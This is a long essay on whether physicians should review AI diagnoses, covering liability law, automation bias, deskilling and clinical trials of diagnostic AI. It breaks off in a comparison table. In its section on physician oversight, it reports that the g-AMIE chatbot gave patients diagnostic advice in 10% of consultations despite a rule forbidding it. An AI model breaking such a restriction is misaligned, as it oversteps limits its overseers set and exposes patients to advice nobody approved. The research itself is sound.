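After a wrong diagnosis, a patient may want to be compensated, to know what happened, to hear somebody admit the mistake and to see that it will not happen again. The argument from accountability is that patients are owed these things when a decision harms them, and that only a person, or an organisation made up of people, can provide them. It also holds that the doctor who made the diagnosis is the right person to do so, because that doctor knew the case and could have decided differently.

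The law supports the premise that AI cannot be responsible for a diagnosis. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which clarifies how English law applies to new technology, concluded that year that AI has no legal personality and so cannot itself be liable.

The premise about the doctor is easier to attack. A hospital can investigate, apologise and pay compensation. It may even be better placed than the radiologist to answer for a mistaken diagnosis, because it chose the software and can stop using it. It can also still answer for the mistake after the radiologist has retired.

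Defenders of the argument can reply that if no clinician considered a patient's X-ray, the hospital can say little about that patient's diagnosis. It can explain why it bought the software and how often the software is wrong, but it would give every other patient the same explanation. This reply has some force, but it overestimates how well doctors can explain their own mistakes. A radiologist who overlooked a shadow can often say only that they did not see it. They can still admit the mistake, learn from it and face discipline if they were careless. The argument therefore shows that somebody with the power to act should take on each patient's case before anything goes wrong. Like the doctor's oath, it does not settle whether this person must look at every image.

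### A second judge

One argument for keeping a doctor responsible for the diagnosis is that software and doctors both make mistakes, but not always the same ones, so a doctor can spot some of the software's errors and stop them from reaching the patient.

According to a MedPage Today report reproduced in Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), an AMA delegate relayed a colleague's story about an AI program that mislabelled a patient's haemoglobin level as HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. The program reported an HbA1c of 11.2 and diagnosed diabetes. A doctor who checked the laboratory results would have seen the mix-up at once.

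How much a doctor's check on the software helps depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose software misses 10 of every 100 cancers on chest X-rays and a radiologist working alone misses 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, the radiologist will catch 8 of the 10 cancers the software misses, and together they will miss only 2. But some tumours are hard for anyone to see, and a radiologist who knows the software found nothing may look less carefully. If the radiologist catches only 2 of the 10, together they will still miss 8.

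Extra checking also produces more false alarms. If the software and the radiologist each wrongly suspect cancer in 10 of every 100 healthy patients, and their mistakes are unrelated, a hospital that follows up every suspicion will give 19 of those 100 patients unnecessary tests.

A doctor may catch errors that a second program would miss when checking the software's diagnosis. Programs developed from similar images are likely to miss similar things, while a doctor may know something that is not in the image, such as that the patient has been coughing up blood. A second program could do the check more cheaply and without getting tired, so this argument for using a doctor holds only if the radiologist has that extra information and uses it. Only trials can show how often radiologists catch the software's errors.

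### The particulars of one patient

A good diagnostic decision depends on facts about the patient and on what the patient cares about. Much of this never reaches the medical record, but a doctor who talks to the patient can learn it. A doctor should therefore make the decision.

Physicians interviewed for *It's still 100% on me* (Mansi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) discussed software that recommends drugs. One pointed out that a patient might have early dementia, be unable to read, have no car to get to the pharmacy or distrust doctors after a bad experience. Another worried about relying on reassuring numbers when the patient in the room looked terrible. These examples therefore bear more directly on treatment than on diagnosis.

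A patient's values don't affect whether a tumour is there, but they matter when somebody has to decide how hard to look for it. After a normal X-ray, a fit fifty-year-old with a persistent cough may well want a CT scan, while a frail ninety-year-old who has decided against cancer treatment may reasonably prefer not to have one. Facts about the patient also affect the diagnosis, since a faint shadow is more likely to be cancer in a heavy smoker.

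But software can now ask patients about such things. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu and colleagues at Google compared a chatbot with 20 primary care doctors in text conversations with actors playing patients. Across 159 scenarios, the chatbot diagnosed more accurately, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26 measures. The doctors were not used to consulting by text, and the actors were not ill. Even so, the case for doctors should not rest on a claim that software cannot hold this kind of conversation. Software can also spend an hour with a patient who needs it without keeping others waiting.

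As Emanuel and Emanuel point out, people often work out what they want during a conversation, and whoever conducts it can influence what they decide. A health service short of CT slots would have a reason to prefer software that leads patients to decline scans. Doctors are under the same pressure to limit scans, but a hidden bias in one national product would affect everybody who used it. This is a reason to keep doctors responsible for the diagnosis and to have the software independently checked.

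The argument also applies more strongly to some doctors than to others. A GP can find out how the patient lives and what they fear, while a radiologist usually knows only what is on the referral form. The physician-in-the-loop rule does not specify which physician must do the review, so a radiologist's signature can satisfy it without helping to fit the decision to the patient's life.

### Trust and reliance

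In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could rely on his regular walks to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. According to Baier, trusting someone means counting on that person's good will, which is why a breach of trust feels like a betrayal.

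Joshua Hatherley applied the distinction between reliance and trust to medicine in *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020). He argued that patients can rely on AI but cannot trust it, and that displacing doctors' authority could leave a deficit of trust in medical care. The full argument is that patients need someone whose good will they can count on, because they are vulnerable and cannot check a diagnosis themselves. Software has no good will, so on this view a doctor has to remain responsible.

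A critic can answer that a doctor's good will does not help detect tumours. A sensible patient might prefer software to a kind doctor if the software misses fewer cancers, and patients have sometimes trusted charming doctors who were incompetent.

Patients can trust a GP who in turn relies on software, so they do not have to choose between the two. The GP's goodwill matters most when accurate software cannot help, such as when someone has to tell the patient about a mistake that the hospital would rather keep quiet. But the GP needs good grounds for relying on the software. Otherwise, the patient's trust in the GP gives the software unjustified credibility.

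### The case against required review

Someone could share all the values behind these arguments and still reject the physician-in-the-loop rule. Organisations could take responsibility for their software and insure it. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance. A health service could also check the software's results across thousands of patients and find patterns of error that no single radiologist could notice.

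The software may also be much better at diagnosis than the person reviewing it. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, cites a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of case studies, more than four times the rate of experienced doctors. The doctors were at a disadvantage because they had to work without colleagues or reference books, but a gap this large is difficult to dismiss.

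Review also takes time. At two minutes each, reading the NHS's 7 million chest X-rays a year would occupy about 150 radiologists full time, who could otherwise be reading CT scans or performing biopsies. Where there are no radiologists, requiring one to review every X-ray means patients wait months or get no diagnosis.

At the AMA's meeting, Leif Knight, a trainee doctor from Rhode Island, warned, as the Council of Europe has, of a two-tier service in which vulnerable patients get "algorithmic care" instead of seeing a physician. Her warning is fair when a doctor is available, but algorithmic care may be a large improvement for a patient who would otherwise see nobody.

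Requiring doctors to review diagnoses gives a government a reason to train them. If it can manage without them, a temporary shortage may become permanent. Patients should not be left waiting with undiagnosed cancers to prevent that, but the risk is a reason to allow autonomous diagnosis task by task rather than wherever doctors are scarce.

### Diabetic eye screening as a hard case

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness. Because it often has no symptoms at first and treatment works best early, people with diabetes need regular eye screening, but many do not get it.

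In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI system for diagnosing diabetic retinopathy. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. If the software detects more than mild retinopathy, it refers the patient to an eye specialist; otherwise it recommends another test in twelve months. No doctor looks at the photographs before the patient gets the result.

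Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people at ten American primary care sites. It detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. However, a specialist can only diagnose patients who attend the examination. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an autonomous AI examination at their clinic or to the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone offered the AI examination completed it, compared with 22% of those referred.

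Retinal screening can meet most of the needs behind keeping a doctor responsible, even if no doctor reviews each photograph. A clinician orders the test and continues to look after the patient. The manufacturer has accepted liability for the system's performance and carries malpractice insurance. The disease usually progresses slowly, so next year's screening may catch what the software misses. Deciding whether the retina is damaged depends little on the patient's values, and a specialist can discuss those before any treatment.

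Autonomous screening software looks for one disease, while a person examining the same eye photographs might notice signs of another, such as glaucoma. A patient who gets a negative result may wrongly conclude that their eyes are healthy.

This test could fit within the AMA's policy because a treating physician can order it. Under the WMA's statement, the test seems to qualify as a well-defined task that AI may perform independently, but it breaks the rule that a physician must review all outputs. Here, the exception for well-defined tasks makes more sense than the review rule.

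Autonomous eye screening was acceptable because it answered a narrow question, its error rate had been measured, and there was a good chance of catching mistakes later. This exception should not extend to chest X-rays without further evidence. A chest X-ray can show dozens of conditions, and a patient whose lung cancer is missed may not have a year to wait for the next chance to detect it.

### The moral crumple zone

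Madeleine Elish, an American anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, and the companies behind it, at the human's expense.

Elish's examples in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Many people nevertheless blamed the operators. Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Because of automation, the pilots had had little practice in handling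 the situation they were left with.

A radiologist could be blamed for a missed cancer that other people's decisions helped cause. The hospital chooses the software, the developer sets the score at which an X-ray counts as suspicious, and managers decide how many X-rays the radiologist must review in a morning, but the radiologist's name is on the report. *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), from the Medical Protection Society, a British doctors' defence organisation, warns that clinicians could become a "liability sink". Doctors may face a negligence claim for rejecting a correct output or for following a wrong one. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If so, the law could push doctors to approve whatever the software produces, which would defeat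 the purpose of having them review it.

Elish's idea is a warning against giving doctors responsibility in name only, not an argument for excusing them. A radiologist who had time to study the X-ray, knew the software's weaknesses and was free to reject its result should answer for a careless reading, because they had control, which a radiologist with thirty seconds for each image did not have. Protecting doctors from liability would move the loss to the patient unless the patient could claim against the hospital or the manufacturer instead.

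### Who answers in law when the cancer is missed

The Medical Protection Society describes a hypothetical case similar to that of the patient with the persistent cough. A 64-year-old man has had a dry cough for three months, and his GP sends him for a chest X-ray. The software highlights nothing. Reassured by this, a consultant radiologist attributes a prominent area near the root of the right lung to the aorta and reports no other significant abnormality. The GP treats the man for acid reflux. Six months later, scans show lung cancer that has spread to his bones, and he dies within months. Experts who review the first X-ray find an abnormality that should have led to more tests.

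Under English law, two cases set the test for whether the radiologist was negligent. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was injured during electroconvulsive therapy because doctors gave him no relaxant drugs and did not restrain him. He lost because doctors disagreed about whether those precautions were necessary. The case established that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what they did. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that this opinion must stand up to logical analysis.

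The radiologist in the hypothetical case would probably be liable, because the abnormality should have prompted further investigation whatever the software found. If the abnormality had been so faint that competent radiologists could reasonably have missed it, the claim would probably fail. A radiologist who did not understand the software, or did not properly check its output, would be in a weaker position, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026).

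Doctors could also face criticism for not using AI. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who fails to use a system that is good at finding tumours. Berz argues that doctors have a duty to use or follow AI only if a hospital or regulator has endorsed the system and they have enough information to judge whether to rely on it for the patient in question. In her view, better average accuracy is not enough, because it could hide repeated errors in a minority group.

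The man's family would also have to show that the mistake changed the outcome. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a patient that a lump under his arm was harmless, and the delay reduced his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have been cured anyway. A family can therefore prove that a radiologist carelessly missed a cancer and still receive little or nothing for the lost chance of survival. This rule affects patients whether a doctor or an AI reads the X-ray.

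In practice, the family of an NHS patient would claim against the hospital trust, which is liable for its employees' negligence. The trust cannot be liable in the same way for software, because software is not a person. But hospitals also owe patients a non-delegable duty of care, so they remain responsible for that care even if they delegate the work. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce concluded that an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable when AI causes the harm the organisation had a duty to prevent, even if the organisation was not negligent in using the AI. This is the best legal support for the view that institutions can be held liable for harm caused by software.

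The outcome is less certain if the trust chose a good product and the radiologist reasonably relied on it, but the product was wrong. Clyde & Co expect the defendant to argue that nobody breached a duty, leaving the patient to claim against the developer instead. The courts have not yet settled this.

In Great Britain, a claim against the AI's developer is difficult. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but Parliament wrote it for physical goods. X-ray equipment with built-in AI might count as a product, while software that a hospital buys separately probably would not. A hospital trust that pays compensation may be able to recover some of it from the developer, especially if their contract provides for this.

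The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its legal statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement is not binding, but courts are likely to take it seriously because the taskforce's chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is one of England's most senior judges. The taskforce found existing law flexible enough for most cases, but many people in healthcare are less confident. When a national commission on regulating medical AI asked for evidence, between 77% and 88% of respondents across all groups thought the legal framework insufficient or seriously incomplete (Browne Jacobson, *AI in healthcare*). The commission published its final recommendations in September (MHRA, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, 2026), and the government has promised to respond. The Law Commission,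 which advises on law reform, is separately reviewing whether software should count as a product.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), lets an injured patient claim against a software manufacturer without proving that anybody was careless. The patient must still show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but a court can presume either point if it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to escape liability. Even so, one missed cancer would not automatically make the software defective, because nobody can expect it to find every tumour. Claims against doctors and hospitals also remain possible, because the directive leaves national rules on fault and contracts in place.

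The EU Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. With less than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve others had draft laws, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Patients in countries that miss the deadline may have to wait to use the new rules, because an individual generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until the country has adopted it. The Medical Protection Society expects the rules to apply in Northern Ireland because of its special trading arrangements with the EU, which could give patients there a claim against a software company that patients in England would not have.

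### How physicians see their own liability

Mansi and colleagues interviewed 19 American physicians in two rounds, showing them a mock-up of a tool that recommends drugs and doses. The physicians assumed they would be blamed for its mistakes. One said that if the tool missed something important, the physician would be the one "killing a patient". Another said, "it's my license that's on the line, not the AI's." Nineteen participants are too few to show how common these views are, and doctors employed by a public hospital usually have less to fear from a claim for damages.

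The interviews show how fear of liability could change what doctors do. American physicians are used to computer warnings about dangerous drugs. They have to click to confirm that they have considered the risk, and the click becomes part of the medical record. The physicians interviewed did not know whether a court would treat looking at an AI recommendation the same way. One wanted to correct the tool's advice for patients with several illnesses but worried about how ticking a feedback box would look in a lawsuit. Another would give the tool only the text already in the patient's notes.

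Lawyers could answer some of these questions in advance. In *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (Mansi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), American lawyers considered a hospital translation tool and thought the law would expect less investigation from a doctor whose hospital required the tool than from one who chose it. An NHS radiologist using software the trust has installed is in a similar position, though English courts might not take the same view. Until someone explains the rules, a worried doctor is safest saying nothing about the software's mistakes, so the next doctor has to discover them again.

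## Whether doctors catch the errors of diagnostic AI

Researchers have tested whether a doctor's check stops an AI's mistakes from reaching the patient, in studies of mammograms, written cases and patients in clinics. Doctors catch some errors, but they also reject many correct diagnoses, and in two recent studies their changes made the AI's diagnoses worse on balance.

### When review improves accuracy

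Having doctors review AI diagnoses improves accuracy only if doctors correct the AI's errors more often than they overrule its correct outputs.

In a hypothetical hospital, software reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 50 wrong. A radiologist reviews the readings and corrects 30 of the errors, but also overrules some of the 950 correct readings. If the radiologist overrules 2% of the correct readings, that adds 19 errors, and the hospital ends up with 11 fewer errors than if it had used the software's results without review. If the radiologist overrules 4%, that adds 38 errors, and the hospital ends up with 8 more than without review.

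Let *e* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the doctor corrects, and *r* the share of correct outputs that the doctor wrongly overrules. Review reduces errors overall when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *r*. In the invented hospital, it stops doing so once the radiologist wrongly overrules about 3.2% of the AI's correct readings.

The more accurate the software, the harder it is for a radiologist's review to improve the results. If the software misread only 10 X-rays in 1,000 and the radiologist still corrected three in five of those errors, the review would fix 6 readings. Wrongly overruling about 0.6% of the other 990 would cancel that gain. A radiologist whose checks were useful last year could therefore make results worse after a software update, even while reading X-rays the same way as before.

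Missing a cancer usually does more harm than raising a false alarm, so the total number of mistakes can mislead. Suppose the 30 errors that the radiologist corrects are all cancers the software missed, and the 38 correct readings they overrule belong to healthy patients, who then have an unnecessary CT scan. Review adds eight mistakes, but most people would accept 38 needless scans to find 30 cancers. Now suppose the 30 corrected errors are all false alarms, and the 19 correct readings that the radiologist overrules are all cancers. Review removes 11 mistakes, but the patients are much worse off. A hospital has to count the two kinds of mistake separately and decide how many false alarms it would accept to find one more cancer.

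All of these comparisons are between doctors using AI and AI alone. Most trials instead compare doctors who have AI with doctors who do not. A doctor can do much better with AI than without it and still do worse than the AI alone.

### Mammograms and colonoscopies

The best evidence that doctors and AI can work well together comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a commercial program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study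 shows*.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of the field by Sánchez (2026), describes a trial in which screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut radiologists' reading by 44%. But finding more cancers does not prove that screening has improved, because some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are often aggressive and which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening round.

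*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results in January. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 women with AI and 93 without. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI support if it did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper end of the interval, an 18% increase, was just within that limit. AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12% goes too far, since chance could explain a difference of 11 women.

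The evidence for a gain in sensitivity is stronger. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers diagnosed by the end of follow-up, compared with 73.8% for ordinary double reading. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so AI-supported screening detected more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. At least one radiologist also read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial could not show how the program would have performed alone or how many of its mistakes the radiologists caught.

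In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, and software can mark possible ones on the live video. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that across 44 randomised trials, this share was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it.

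Results in ordinary practice have been less consistent. ReachMD describes a trial in which ten examiners, who had each performed more than 10,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 34.5% of examinations with AI and 32.9% without, a difference that chance could explain. In a much larger study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) supplied the software to randomly selected hospitals for American veterans. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that, over more than 334,000 colonoscopies, detection rose by 4 percentage points at the hospitals that adopted the software and fell slightly at those that did not.

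### Language models and written cases

Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can discuss a case in ordinary language. Much of the argument about whether doctors should use them began with a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues. They gave 50 doctors, 24 of them still in training, an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some of the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their normal reference sources. Graders scored the doctors' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the next steps they proposed.

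*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* cites median scores of 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez. The doctors may have benefited so little from it because they dismissed answers that differed from their own, or because their questions did not draw out its best answers.

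Sánchez, who excluded preprints from his review, treats this as the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis with AI. A newer trial found a large benefit. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, tested RaDaR, a model they had trained to recognise rare diseases. Of the 84 doctors enrolled, 76 finished, each trying to diagnose five cases from their own specialty. Without help, both groups got fewer than 14% right. The group given internet search reached 28.0%, and the group given both search and RaDaR reached 49.4% in about the same time.

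Doctors may gain most from AI when diagnosing rare diseases, because no doctor can know thousands of them. Chen and colleagues also ran RaDaR on the past records of 113 patients with rare diseases. In 61% of cases, it listed the correct disease before the patient's doctors first recorded suspecting it. But it could list up to ten diseases, and someone would have had to decide which to investigate.

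Neither trial reported enough to show how often the doctors corrected the AI and how often they wrongly overruled it, but a study of skin disease did. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing the answer from a system called CORA, along with the guideline and textbook passages it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven improved and only one got worse.

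CORA helped the doctors, but it would have been more accurate without their review. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors corrected 31 of its 92 errors but rejected 67 of its 644 correct answers, so they ended up with 36 fewer correct answers than CORA alone.

The doctors caught CORA's errors only when they had chosen the right answer before seeing CORA's. In 31 cases they kept that answer, and in another 17 they switched to CORA's wrong one. In the remaining 44, the doctor had been wrong from the start, and none reached the right answer on a second look.

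The doctors answered exam questions without seeing patients, and the researchers used only questions for which CORA classified the source material it found as sufficient, which probably made its performance look better. No comparison group of doctors reconsidered their answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from a second try.

### When a doctor must approve the diagnosis

Google's researchers have tested an arrangement close to the WMA's physician-in-the-loop rule. Their system, g-AMIE, is a restricted version of the chatbot that Tu and colleagues compared with primary care doctors. It asks patients about their symptoms and history but must not give them a diagnosis or recommend treatment, and a second program checks its messages for such advice before the patient sees them. It then writes up the case, proposes a diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.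 A doctor reads and edits all of this, then either approves the message or arranges to speak to the patient.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 60 scenarios with actors playing the patients. For comparison, the actors also took each scenario to a less experienced primary care doctor and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, both working under the same restrictions as the AI. The overseeing doctors had a median of 12 years' experience and did not know who or what had taken the history.

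g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of the scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the less experienced doctors and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. It asked about 64% of the warning symptoms that examiners thought important, while the two groups of clinicians asked about 40% and 52%. It broke the rule against giving advice in 10% of consultations. The doctors broke it in 28%.

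The overseeing doctors' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only about 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13, so this oversight failed the condition for useful review. The same doctors did better with human work, improving about 12 of the 60 diagnoses proposed by less experienced doctors. They were competent to supervise those doctors, but not software that was better at diagnosis than those doctors were.

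Review can have other benefits. Overseers shortened g-AMIE's wordy notes and added instructions on when a patient needed more urgent care. In an example that Vedadi and colleagues publish, the software's note didn't mention that the patient might have to go into hospital, an omission that a doctor should notice. The edits also did less damage to the treatment plans than to the diagnoses. Oversight took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had in earlier research.

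The study probably makes clinicians look worse than they are, because they worked by text, under restrictions that no clinic imposes, with people acting as patients. But the overseeing doctors had the full transcript, could change anything, and were told to act as if they would be responsible for the patient. Many radiologists work in worse conditions. Requiring the doctors' approval kept someone answerable for each diagnosis but made the diagnoses slightly less accurate.

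### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

Software can also check the clinician's work. Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years' training and a supervised internship. A tool called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the officer's notes during the consultation, but the officer still makes every decision. The tool shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red warning for a serious risk. The officer has to acknowledge a red warning before going on.

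Michigan Public (2026) reports that an officer named Njeri listened to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh that can indicate a heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day and credited the tool. A specialist confirmed the defect.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared officers with and without AI Consult over 39,849 visits. Staff from Penda and OpenAI ran the study together. Independent doctors who read the officers' notes judged that those with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The doctors saw only the notes, so an officer who writes fuller ones because the software prompts for them will look like a better diagnostician, whether or not their diagnoses are more accurate. When clinic staff telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling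 better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not significant.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that assigned 103 clinical officers, who saw 9,691 patients, to work with or without AI Consult. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the range of uncertainty ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that the tool made patients healthier. It could easily have missed a small benefit, because treatment rarely failed in either group and Penda's standards were already high. Experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in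 the AI group's notes as better.

Part of the explanation may be that the officers often did not follow the tool's advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel judged their response unjustified in 71.6%. Since so few of the warnings were bad, in most of these unjustified responses the officers must have failed to follow good advice.

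### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led to its rejection. The clearest demonstration is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists classified only 20% correctly, and even the very experienced ones only 46%. The experiment used far more wrong suggestions than good software would make, though rarer errors might be even harder to spot.

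Evidence that looks reassuring can make automation bias worse. In the study of skin disease, doctors judged whether the passages that CORA cited supported its answer. When a doctor had been right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a citation supported CORA's answer. A passage can be about the correct disease and seem to support an answer without containing any evidence for it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which citations looked convincing, so some doctors may have seen support because they were already changing their minds.

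AI can also make doctors overconfident. In Chen and colleagues' trial, doctors with RaDaR had high or very high confidence in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% for doctors with only an internet search. A patient whose doctor doubts a wrong diagnosis may still get another test or a second opinion.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss correct advice, as the Kenyan officers often did. It gets less attention, perhaps because people don't think of it as a computer error. It was the more common mistake in the skin study because CORA was right so often. Doctors who started with a wrong answer rejected CORA's correct one in 61 cases, while doctors gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 17 cases.

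The same doctors accepted some of the AI's errors and rejected some of its correct answers, so telling them to trust AI more, or less, would not solve the problem. A more sceptical doctor catches more errors but also rejects more correct answers. Review improves only when doctors get better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Knowing about the danger may not be enough, since Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model still misled doctors who had been trained in how AI works.

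### Deskilling

Doctors can catch AI's errors only while they can still make the diagnosis themselves. If relying on AI eroded that skill, they would catch fewer errors over time. Colonoscopy offers the best tests of this deskilling, because researchers can switch the software off and count what doctors find without it.

A 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, summarised by Zhou, made famous the worry that doctors lose skill when they use AI. It covered four centres that began using AI in late 2021, and compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of unaided examinations in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

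This observational study compared two periods, so it cannot show that AI caused the fall in detection. Other things may have changed between the periods, and the study included no centres without AI, where detection might also have been falling. The patients may also have differed. After the software arrived, some patients were examined with it and some without, and the published account does not make clear whether chance alone decided which. The share of men rose, which should have raised detection because men had more adenomas. The researchers adjusted for sex and other known differences, such as age, but could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

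The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and doctors who hurry find fewer adenomas. If doctors became quicker or less attentive whenever the software was off, that would be a different problem for patients from doctors losing the ability to recognise an adenoma. Three months is too short to show whether any loss lasts. The doctors also found large or otherwise advanced adenomas about as often as before.

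Later studies have not found the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, so AI made little difference. The seven inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for the kinds of patients they saw, the inexperienced doctors performed about as well at the end as they had at the start.

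The Norwegian study was better suited to the question because the researchers planned the comparison in advance and followed each doctor through all three periods. But it had only 13 doctors, some of whom did very few examinations in the last period, and its margin of error does not rule out a modest decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues report a three-year study of one Japanese hospital that found no sign of deskilling. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers explain that doctors who were good at finding adenomas with AI stayed good without it. But these doctors alternated between rooms with and without the software, which may have kept them in practice.

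Together, the studies give no good reason to think that a few months of using AI ruins an experienced doctor's skills. They provide much less evidence about radiologists who train with AI from the first day and never build up those skills. Software can also teach its users. During Korom and colleagues' study, the share of visits in which the Kenyan officers' notes set off a red warning fell from 45% to 35%, apparently because the officers had learned what would trigger one.

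### Doctors, AI and both together

The table compares the three arrangements where the trials allow it. The percentages measure different things, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Study | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers that breast screening detected | Gommers and colleagues | 73.8% (two radiologists) | Not tested | 80.5% |
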